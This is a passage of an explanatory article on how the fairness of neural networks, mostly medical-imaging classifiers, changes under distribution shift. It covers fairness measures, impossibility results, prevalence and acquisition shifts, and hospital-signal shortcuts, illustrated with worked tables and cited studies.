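# Fairness under distribution shift in deep neural networks

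## What do fairness and distribution shift mean for a neural network?

Fairness under distribution shift is about whether a machine-learning model that predicts equally well for different groups of people in one setting still does so in another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a network on US cases to recognise skin conditions. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other US cases, but by up to 12.86 points on cases from Colombia.

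Both tests used the same network but different patients and photographs. A model's training distribution is the mix of cases it learns from, and its deployment distribution is the mix it is used on. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. A data source is the hospital, region, dataset or device that a set of examples comes from. A group is a set of people who share a value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age band. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure, such as the share of sick patients a model misses.

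### From an input to a decision

A neural network computes its output in layers. Take one that looks for fluid in the lungs on a chest X-ray. Its input is a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and bends each sum with a simple fixed function. After the last of these layers the image has become a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, the representation. One further step turns the representation into a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision to flag the patient or not. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, describe this chain, which in symbols is

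$$x \;\rightarrow\; z = g(x) \;\rightarrow\; r = h(z) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{y} = 1 \text{ if } r \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ the representation, $r$ the score and $\tau$ the threshold. The patient's group appears nowhere in the chain. It can still affect every link, because inputs carry traces of it: a model can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy, to take an example from *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

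The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm is $k$ times as bad as a missed case and the score is a true probability, a threshold of $k/(k+1)$ minimizes the expected harm. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) bases its analysis on this rule. Under it, a hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm ($k = 1/9$) should flag everyone who scores 0.1 or more.

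Training sets the weights in those sums. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, in the technical literature) looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the score moves away from the correct label $y_i$. Each example counts equally, so a subset that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, and the network can do badly on it without raising the average loss much.

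In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so labelling all of them dark-haired would add less than one percentage point to a network's average error. A network that did this could use sex as a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't reliably linked to it elsewhere. On new photographs, the trained network was right 94.8% of the time overall, but 41.1% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour.

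That network had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every combination, so what it had learned about the rare cases did not carry over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights heavily enough to stop the network from fitting every training example. With this penalty, accuracy was low on the worst combination even in training, at 40.4% compared with 95.7% on average.

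### Four measures, one table

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B. A network gives each patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the hospital flags anyone who scores 0.5 or above.

| | Group A, sick | Group A, well | Group B, sick | Group B, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (flagged) | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Score 0.2 (not flagged) | 100 | 400 | 160 | 640 |
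| Total | 500 | 500 | 320 | 680 |

The base rate, the share of people who truly have the outcome, is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. In the formulas below, $Y$ is the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the decision, $R$ the score and $G$ the group.

Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive decisions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The network flags 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, so demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points. The measure doesn't depend on who is sick. It makes most sense for hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions of each group to be selected.

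Equalized odds compares people whose true outcome is the same:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

For $y=1$ this is the true-positive rate, which is 400/500 = 80% in group A and 160/320 = 50% in group B. For $y=0$ it is the false-positive rate, which is 100/500 = 20% in group A and 40/680 = 5.9% in group B. Both halves of the criterion fail because group A has more false alarms and group B has more missed disease.

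Calibration by group asks whether a score means the same thing for everyone:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

The scores are exactly calibrated by group. Of the people who score 0.8, 400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B are sick, which is 80% in each group. Of those who score 0.2, 100 of 500 in group A and 160 of 800 in group B are sick, which is 20% in each.

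Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever listed subset the model handles worst:

$$\min_{s} \; P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \text{subset } s)$$

Its value depends heavily on which subsets are listed. If they are groups A and B, the value is 80%, because the network is right about 800 people in each. If they are the four columns of the table, as in the CelebA experiment, the value is 50%, the accuracy on sick members of group B. Because the measure is only the lowest accuracy among the subsets, it can rise without the gap between groups narrowing.

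### Why the measures conflict

The same decisions pass one of these tests perfectly and fail two others badly. Better engineering can reduce the failures, but it cannot in general remove them all when base rates differ between groups.

The first conflict is between demographic parity and equalized odds. A group with base rate $p$ receives positive decisions at the rate $p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, they receive positive decisions at different rates, unless TPR equals FPR and the decision is no better than chance. Even a perfect classifier would flag 50% of group A and 32% of group B, because those are their base rates. Parikh and colleagues cite a bound showing that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least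 the difference in base rates, here 18 percentage points.

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became public through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the imbalance follows from the reliability once base rates differ, and in the Florida data they did: 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any table of counts:

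$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FNR is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for group B, matching the counts. If an improved network found 80% of the sick people in group B, as in group A, and the PPV stayed at 80%, group B's false-positive rate would be 9.4%, less than half of group A's.

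Chouldechova's identity concerns decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score $s_1$ for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score $s_0$ for truly negative people in both groups. A scoring rule can meet all three only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate $p$, so $p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$, which rearranges to $p(1-s_1) = (1-p)s_0$. For given $s_1$ and $s_0$, only one value of $p$ satisfies this, so the groups must have equal base rates unless $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates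 or nearly perfect prediction.

Both impossibility results apply the competing demands to a single output, but a system has two, a score and a decision. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can sometimes produce decisions with equal error rates at a single threshold for everyone. In the table above, the hospital could flag a random 68% of the high scorers in group A, and all the high scorers plus a random 8% of the low scorers in group B. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 54% and a false-positive rate of 13.5%. If flagged and unflagged people are given scores of 0.80 and 0.35 in group A, and 0.65 and 0.20 in group B, the scores are calibrated and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces those decisions. However, the share of sick people found in group A falls sharply, from 80% to 54%, and 80% of flagged people are sick in group A compared with 65% in group B. More informative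 inputs allow more such solutions, and Reich and Vijaykumar report removing the error gaps in COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated.

Ordinary training tends towards calibration. The score with the lowest possible average squared loss is the true probability of the outcome given the input, and that score is calibrated in every group that can be identified from the inputs. *Classification* illustrates this with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, fitted to census data on income from three US states. Its scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, although the training did not require this. The example does not use a neural network, and its test data come from the same population as its training data.

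Choosing between fairness measures takes more than mathematics. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and being flagged as high-risk affects a person very differently if it leads to extra care than if it leads to a longer prison sentence. Here, "unfair" therefore means only that a stated measure differs between stated groups on stated data. Such a difference does not show what caused it. As *Classification* stresses, a gap of the same size can come from the decision-maker or from an inequality that already existed.

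### Kinds of shift

All of these quantities describe a model on a particular population, so they can change when the population does. The effect depends on which part of the population changed.

A demographic shift is a change in the makeup of the population. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the European Union, where migration has changed the non-native share of the population within a few years. A covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look, as when a clinic photographs skin with a different camera.

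In a prevalence shift, outcome rates change. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a new contraceptive pill, which may make a disease more common among women and leave men unaffected. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies shifts like this, where prevalence can change by a different amount in each group, but the distribution of features among each group's sick people and among its healthy people stays the same.

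Labels can also change while the patients stay the same. One hospital may record a skin cancer based on a dermatologist's reading of a photograph, while another does so only after a biopsy. This annotation shift is hard to distinguish from a prevalence shift using the records alone. Parikh and colleagues list updated diagnostic criteria among the causes of changing prevalence, yet new criteria can raise the recorded rate of a disease even when no one's health has changed.

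Several of these changes often happen together, as a compound shift. Schrouff and colleagues describe a new imaging device that produces different-looking images and reaches some demographic groups sooner than others. Those groups may be healthier or sicker than average, so the inputs, the patient population and the outcome rates can all change at once. Barrainkua and colleagues think most real shifts are compound.

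The terminology is less settled than the concepts. "Covariate shift" and "label shift" have at least three senses in the fairness literature alone, including the one in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey.

| Work | "Covariate shift" | "Label shift" |
|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues | Inputs differ even among people with the same causes behind them (for a skin photograph, the same group and condition) | Outcome rates, or ways of assigning labels, differ among people with the same causes behind the outcome |
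| Barrainkua and colleagues | The distribution of inputs differs, but the same input from the same group still implies the same chance of the outcome | Outcome rates differ, but people with the same outcome and group still have the same distribution of inputs |
| *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* | The distribution of inputs differs | The distribution of labels differs, including through classes absent from training |

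Suppose a lung disease becomes more common and nothing else changes. More X-rays now show signs of it, so the input distribution changes along with the outcome rate. This is both covariate shift and label shift under the definitions in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, but only label shift for Schrouff and for Barrainkua. A method with a guarantee "under covariate shift" may or may not cover this case. It is safer to call a change in outcome rates "prevalence shift" and to reserve "covariate shift" for a change in how inputs look among people of the same group with the same condition.

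Any of these kinds of shift may change only the proportions of familiar cases, or it may bring cases that the training data never contained. Sagawa and colleagues formalize the first, milder possibility. They treat the training distribution as a mixture of known subsets $P_1, \dots, P_m$ and allow the deployment distribution to be any other mixture of them, $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where the weights $q_g$ add up to one. Accuracy on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy. For the network in the table, that is 50%, which is the accuracy it would have at a clinic that saw only sick members of group B.

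A network's past error rates are no longer a reliable guide when the cases themselves are new. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists labels that did not exist in training, new values of the sensitive attribute, and new kinds of input, such as cartoons after photographs. A new camera can have the same effect, because it changes the images within each subset even if the subsets stay the same. A demographic shift can either change the mix of familiar cases or introduce new ones. If a hospital's patients grow older on average, the network's old error rates for each age band remain a reasonable guide. If the hospital starts to admit children and the network learned only from adults, there is no past error rate for children.

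## How can an unchanged model become unfair when the population changes?

After training, a network's weights stay fixed until the next update, so the same X-ray always gets the same score. The network's fairness gap can still change, because it is a difference between the groups' averages, and those can change when the people in the groups change.

### Hidden conditions

Suppose a hospital takes chest X-rays on an old and a new machine and doesn't record which machine took which image. On images from the old machine, a network finds 85% of the sick patients in each of two groups, A and B. On images from the new machine, it still finds 85% in group A but only 65% in group B. While the new machine takes 10% of the images, the network finds 83% of group B's sick patients overall, 2 percentage points fewer than in group A. A validation study with 1,000 sick patients in each group could not reliably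 distinguish this gap from zero, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. If the hospital later takes 90% of its images on the new machine, the same network finds only 67% of group B's sick patients, and the gap grows to 18 points.

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, explain the loss of fairness in this way. Let $q_d$ be the share of cases that fall under a hidden condition $d$, such as the type of machine, and let $\Delta_d$ be the gap among those cases. The overall gap is the weighted average

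$$\Delta = \sum_d q_d \, \Delta_d$$

which is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 before the change and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 after it. The gap on each machine is the same throughout. Only the weights differ.

One of the formula's two assumptions is that the same group is worse off under every condition. In their main text, An and colleagues average the sizes of the gaps without regard to which group is worse off, which is correct only under this assumption. The proof in their appendix keeps the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps can cancel. If the network misses disease 20 percentage points more often in group B on one machine and 20 points more often in group A on the other, a hospital that uses both machines equally will measure no gap. A hospital that takes 90% of its images on one machine will measure a gap of 16 points.

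An and colleagues prove that a network with no gap between groups under any single condition has no gap under any mix of conditions. But they also assume that every group has the same mix, among both its sick and its healthy members. This follows from treating all the factors behind an image as independent of one another. The assumption may not hold in real hospitals, because a group that mostly attends one clinic will mostly have its images taken on that clinic's machine. Suppose the network finds 90% of sick patients on an old machine and 70% on a new one, in both groups. If 10% of group A's sick patients and 50% of group B's go to the new machine, the network finds 88% of them in group A and 80% in group B. The proof doesn't rule out this gap, because the two groups have different mixes of machines.

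One experiment tested the idea on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids. The network had to name each object's shape, with colour standing in for the sensitive attribute and size as the hidden condition. One network was trained with a method that also penalises unfairness on the training data. It stayed accurate and fair when objects were mostly small in training and mostly large in the test, and when most red objects were cubes in training and capsules in the test. When it had seen only small objects and the test showed only large ones, it did badly on both accuracy and fairness. Large objects had a weight of zero in training, so the training data placed no limit on the fairness gap among them. In the original collection of pictures, size varies independently of colour and shape, which makes the second assumption much easier to meet than it would be in a clinic.

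### Changing base rates

A gap can also open without hidden conditions, when the base rate changes in one group. Suppose a network that detects a disease has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, and the base rate is 20% in both. The base rate in group B then rises to 50%, while sick and healthy people look the same as before.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 20% (group A throughout, group B before) | Base rate 50% (group B after) |
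|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 160 | 400 |
| Sick, missed | 40 | 100 |
| Well, flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Well, not flagged | 720 | 450 |
| Positive rate | 24% | 45% |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 67% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% |

Equalized odds still holds exactly, because the network flags 400 of 500 sick people in group B and 50 of 500 healthy ones, the same rates as in group A. Demographic parity, which held before, now fails by 21 percentage points. The positive rate rises by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, here 0.7 points, for each extra point of base rate, so a 30-point increase in base rate adds 21 points. The rise is larger for a more accurate network, and a perfect one would have a gap of 30 points.

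Per 1,000 people, group B gets 240 more correct flags than before and 30 fewer false alarms, so it would be odd to call that gap an injustice in a hospital.

The share of flagged people who are sick also rises from 67% to 89% in group B, so a flag no longer means the same thing in both groups. The same is true of a score. By Bayes' rule, a rise in the base rate from 20% to 50% quadruples every group B member's odds of being sick. If a score of 0.5 used to mean a 50% risk, it now means an 80% risk in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the network doesn't flag anyone in group B who scores between 0.2 and 0.5, although each of them is now more likely than not to be sick. This doesn't violate equalized odds, because the network still misses one in five sick people in both groups.

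*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves two general results. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds will still satisfy it after any prevalence shift of this kind. However, a classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates unless it is no better than chance in each group or the groups' base rates change in a fixed proportion to each other. In the example, preserving demographic parity would require both groups' base rates to rise by the same number of points.

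Base rates can differ between data sources by more than 70 percentage points. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports malignant masses in 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University, 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from the iCAD dataset. iCAD has only two benign cases, too few to estimate a false-positive rate for any group.

The example's weak point is its assumption that sick people and healthy people each keep looking the same when the base rate changes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that when a test developed where a disease is common is used where it is rarer, it typically detects a smaller share of sick people and raises fewer false alarms among healthy people. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) likewise found that higher prevalence went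 with higher true-positive and false-positive rates across a large sample of diagnostic studies. One likely reason is that specialist clinics see more advanced disease than family doctors do, and advanced disease is easier to detect. If group B's true-positive rate rose to 85% and its false-positive rate to 15% along with its base rate, equalized odds would fail by 5 percentage points on both rates. Severity would then be a hidden condition with a different mix in each group. However, the result from Murad and colleagues is a correlation across studies and doesn't show how much the rates would change in one hospital as a disease spread.

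### Each group's own change

Whatever the cause, the new gap depends on the old gap and on how much each group's performance has changed. For any measure that one can compute separately for each group, let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the values on the training distribution and $m'_A$ and $m'_B$ the values on the deployment distribution. Write the changes as $c_A = m'_A - m_A$ and $c_B = m'_B - m_B$. Substituting $m'_A = m_A + c_A$ and $m'_B = m_B + c_B$ gives

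$$m'_A - m'_B = (m_A - m_B) + (c_A - c_B)$$

The new gap is the old gap plus the difference between the two changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, use this identity to take fairness gaps apart. For one of their chest X-ray models, the gap between women's and men's false-positive rates went from −0.1 to 3.2 points on another hospital's images, as the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. (The rounded figures add up to 3.0.)

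The identity follows from the definitions alone, but it shows how little a model's average performance reveals about its fairness. If both groups lose the same amount of performance, the model gets worse but the gap stays the same. If only the better-served group loses performance, the gap shrinks even though neither group's performance has improved.

Both patterns appear in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which followed unchanged models for ten years. The researchers trained three models on surgery performed in 2013 by the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then applied the models to about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Over the whole study, women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

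All three models lost accuracy for both sexes, and the accuracy gap between women and men widened in each. Accuracy had been 9 to 12.5 points higher for women, so the wider gap means men lost more. The readmission model got worse overall, while its gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable. In the pneumonia model, calibration stayed steady for women and deteriorated for men, so the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed even as their accuracy gap grew, and monitoring only one of these gaps would have been misleading about the other.

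Davis and colleagues used random forests, not neural networks. The identity applies to both, but the changes may differ in size for neural networks. The study was also exploratory. It did not correct for its many comparisons or establish which changes in patients or care caused the gaps to change.

### When does a gap carry over?

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, worked out conditions under which error rates and fairness gaps stay the same, and Schrouff and colleagues list them compactly. These conditions help identify in advance which gaps a given change can affect. Let $X$ be the inputs the model uses, $Y$ the outcome, $G$ the group and $E$ the setting (training or deployment). The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

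| What stays the same | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error rate among people with the same inputs | $Y \perp E \mid X$ |
| Demographic parity gap | $X \perp E \mid G$ |
| Equalized odds gap | $X \perp E \mid Y, G$ |

A network's error rate for a given input stays the same if people with that input have the same chance of the outcome in both settings. The overall error rate can still change, because the mix of inputs can. A network that gets 5% of sharp images and 30% of blurred ones wrong has an overall error rate of 7.5% if a tenth of the images are blurred, and 17.5% if half are. Singh and colleagues therefore reweight the training cases to match the new mix of inputs before they compute the overall rate.

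A rise in prevalence breaks this condition, as in the example of the score of 0.5 that came to mean an 80% risk. A change in measurement can also break it. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model predicts flu from age, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinicians take the temperature at some sites, while patients report their own at others, so the chance of flu at a given reading differs between sites. A model that uses only age and exposure satisfies the condition, even if some sites see more children than others.

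An unchanged network keeps the same demographic parity gap if the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. A new scanner breaks this condition because it changes everyone's images. A rise in disease prevalence within a group breaks it too, because more of that group's images show disease. New rules for labelling cases do not break it, because they change neither the images nor the network's decisions.

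The equalized odds gap is sure to stay the same only if the distribution of inputs stays the same among the sick members of each group and among the healthy members. The base-rate example relies on this assumption. Changes in labelling can affect this gap. If a clinic starts to label only biopsy-confirmed cases as skin cancer, different patients count as sick, and their photographs differ too.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) name most of these changes in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. An acquisition shift is a change of scanner or imaging protocol, and a manifestation shift is a change in how the disease itself appears. The table below applies the three conditions to each kind of change, for a task in which the disease determines what the image looks like.

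| Change | Error rate, same inputs | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups change in relative size | Safe if the inputs reveal the group | Safe | Safe |
| Disease becomes more common in one group | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Acquisition shift | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Manifestation shift | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Annotation shift (new labelling rules) | At risk | Safe | At risk |

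"Safe" means that the gap stays the same size, so a network that was unfair remains equally unfair. "At risk" means that the gap is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. It may still do so if the network is unaffected by what the new scanner changed, or if performance drops equally for both groups. Compound shifts combine several rows. For example, the new imaging device that Schrouff and colleagues describe, which reaches some groups before others, can violate all three conditions at once.

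The table would look different if the image determined the label. To check whether it did, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image could have changed the label. Editing could have changed a radiologist's reading but not a biopsy result. If the labels are readings, an epidemic changes which images the radiologist sees but not how the radiologist labels any one of them, so the condition for the error rate can still hold. The condition for equalized odds generally doesn't, because misread healthy images now make up a smaller share of those labelled as diseased. It isn't always clear whether the image determined the label, since labels that researchers extract from radiology reports may reflect blood tests as well as the image.

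A developer who wants both the error rate and equalized odds to carry over also needs each group's base rate to stay the same, if the network's inputs include the group. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a given image within a group equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by how much more common that image is among the sick than among the healthy. The first condition fixes the odds for each image and the third fixes the multiplier, so the base rate is fixed too. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach excludes shifts in the direct causes of the outcome, such as a site where people have more exposure to the virus. They also point out that the demographic parity condition is the only one a developer can check without labelled cases from the new setting.

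## How does combining data from several sources lead a network to unequal errors?

Developers often pool images from several hospitals to give a network more examples and more variety. Pooling can also make the network's errors unequal, even if the populations don't change afterwards. A disease is usually more common at some hospitals than at others, and images carry marks of the hospital that produced them, such as a scanner's contrast setting. In the pooled data, the mark of a hospital with many sick patients predicts disease, so a network can lower its average loss by using the mark as a shortcut. Within a single hospital, the mark doesn't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, because every image there carries it.

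### Two hospitals, one threshold

Suppose a disease affects 40% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, and a network trains on equally many images from each. One patient at each hospital has a faint shadow on the X-ray, which is three times as common among sick people as among healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease are the base-rate odds times three:

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 3 = 2, \text{ a risk of } 67\% \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3}, \text{ a risk of } 25\%$$

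A network that could not distinguish the hospitals would give both patients a score of 50%, based on the pooled base rate of 25%. Ordinary training favours scores of 67% for the patient at A and 25% for the patient at B, because they fit each hospital's patients better. If both patients are sick and the threshold is 50%, the network flags the one at A and misses the one at B.

To calculate error rates from this, suppose that each X-ray shows a clear shadow, a faint shadow or no shadow, and that each of these findings is equally informative at both hospitals.

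| X-ray shows | Share of sick people | Share of healthy people | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shadow | 50% | 2% | 94% | 74% |
| Faint shadow | 30% | 10% | 67% | 25% |
| No shadow | 20% | 88% | 13% | 2% |

At A, the network flags both clear and faint shadows, so it finds 80% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 12% of healthy ones. At B, it flags only clear shadows, so it finds 50% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 2% of healthy ones.

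Any demographic group that mostly attends B will then have more missed cases. If 80% of group 1's sick patients go to A and 80% of group 2's go to B, the network finds 74% of sick patients in group 1 and 56% in group 2. Writing $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the shares of each group's sick patients who attend A, the gap is

$$(w_1 - w_2)(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) = 0.6 \times 30 = 18 \text{ percentage points}$$

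This can happen even if the images contain no trace of a patient's group. As with the old and new X-ray machines, the gap arises because the groups are spread differently across the sources. Here, however, the images are equally good at both hospitals, and the difference in detection comes entirely from the base rates in the training data.

### In what sense is this an error?

On the pooled data, the scores are correct. Of every 1,000 patients at B, 120 have a faint shadow and 30 of those are sick, or 25%. At A, 120 of the 180 with a faint shadow are sick, or 67%. A doctor who knew the base rate at B would also worry less about a faint shadow there. If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, the 50% threshold minimizes expected harm at both hospitals. Calibration again conflicts with equalized odds, this time across hospitals instead of groups. Hospital B could match A's detection rate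 by lowering its threshold to 25%, but its false-positive rate would rise from 2% to 12%.

The scores become wrong when the mark no longer indicates the same base rate. Suppose B opens a specialist clinic, and doctors elsewhere refer so many suspected cases that 40% of B's patients now have the disease. A faint shadow at B now means a 67% risk. Because B's scanner hasn't changed, the network still gives it 25% and still misses half of the sick patients. With correct scores and the same threshold, it would miss a fifth. A change of equipment can also make the scores wrong, even if the patients stay the same. If A buys the scanner that B uses, its images may start to get B's low scores. At a third hospital, the scores may depend on whether its images look more like A's or B's.

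Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe shortcuts in these terms. They argue that ordinary training calibrates the images with a given mark to the base rate among those images. A standard formula moves a score $r$ from its own base rate $\pi$ to a common reference rate $\pi^*$:

$$r^* = \frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r + \frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

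With a reference rate of 25%, the scores of 67% at A and 25% at B both become 50%. The two patients now get the same decision, but their scores no longer match the true risk at either hospital.

Kina and Petersen's experiments used chest drains instead of hospitals. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a drain on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. In the training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a drain, and the imbalance was reversed in the images without pneumothorax. They used AUROC to measure how well a network ranked patients. AUROC is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the sick patients had no drain and the healthy ones did, an ordinarily trained network reached only 0.23, which means it usually ranked healthy patients above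 sick ones.

Recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without drains raised this figure to 0.73. The network had therefore also learned something about the disease, which its original scores had obscured. For the opposite comparison, between sick patients with drains and healthy patients without them, the figure fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped. Each of these results comes from a small test set, and the correction requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain.

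### Four collections of chest X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and treated each as one hospital. They trained networks to predict nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding". The base rates differ widely between the collections, as these four labels show.

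| | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Number of images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |

Compton and colleagues trained one network on images from a single hospital and another of the same kind on images from that hospital plus a second one, then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. They made 108 such comparisons, covering four starting hospitals, three possible additions for each and nine labels, and trained every network three times from different random starts. They recorded the worst-group accuracy over four groups: the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital.

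Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). This share is surprisingly high, because the added images came from a hospital that was also in the test, which made the training distribution more like the test distribution. Part of the benefit in the other comparisons came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues cut the pooled data to the size of the single-hospital data, pooling lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

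An average would have hidden many of these losses. An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 radiographs from three hospital systems. According to Compton and colleagues, training on two sources improved average accuracy and AUROC on a test set that combined them. A shortcut can produce such a gain. In the example of hospitals A and B, 80% of sick patients but only 40% of healthy ones attend A. A network that recognized only the hospital would reach an AUROC of 0.70 on the combined patients, although it could not distinguish sick from healthy patients within either hospital.

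### Hospital marks in a few pixels

A network can use such a shortcut only if it can recognize the hospital from the image. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify which of four hospitals an X-ray came from, using only a square cut from its centre. The networks were right 99.4% of the time with squares of 128 by 128 pixels and 73% of the time with squares of 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. From the 8 by 8 squares, they could also distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. Squares this small can hardly show a patient's anatomy, so the signal probably comes from how the hospitals capture and process their images.

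Networks trained only to detect disease also pick up the hospital signal. Compton and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict the hospital from the representations of 90 such networks. They did this separately for sick and healthy patients, so the classifiers could not rely on differences in disease rates between hospitals. The classifiers were almost always right, even for hospitals whose images the network had not been trained on. Linear classifiers predicted disease from the same representations with only 70–80% accuracy. The hospital signal was also spread across the numbers in each representation, so deleting a few of them would not remove it.

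Encoding the hospital doesn't prove that the networks used it to predict disease, because networks trained at a single hospital encoded it too, even though it could not have helped them in training. The evidence that the networks used the hospital comes from the pattern of errors.

### Did the shortcut cause the losses?

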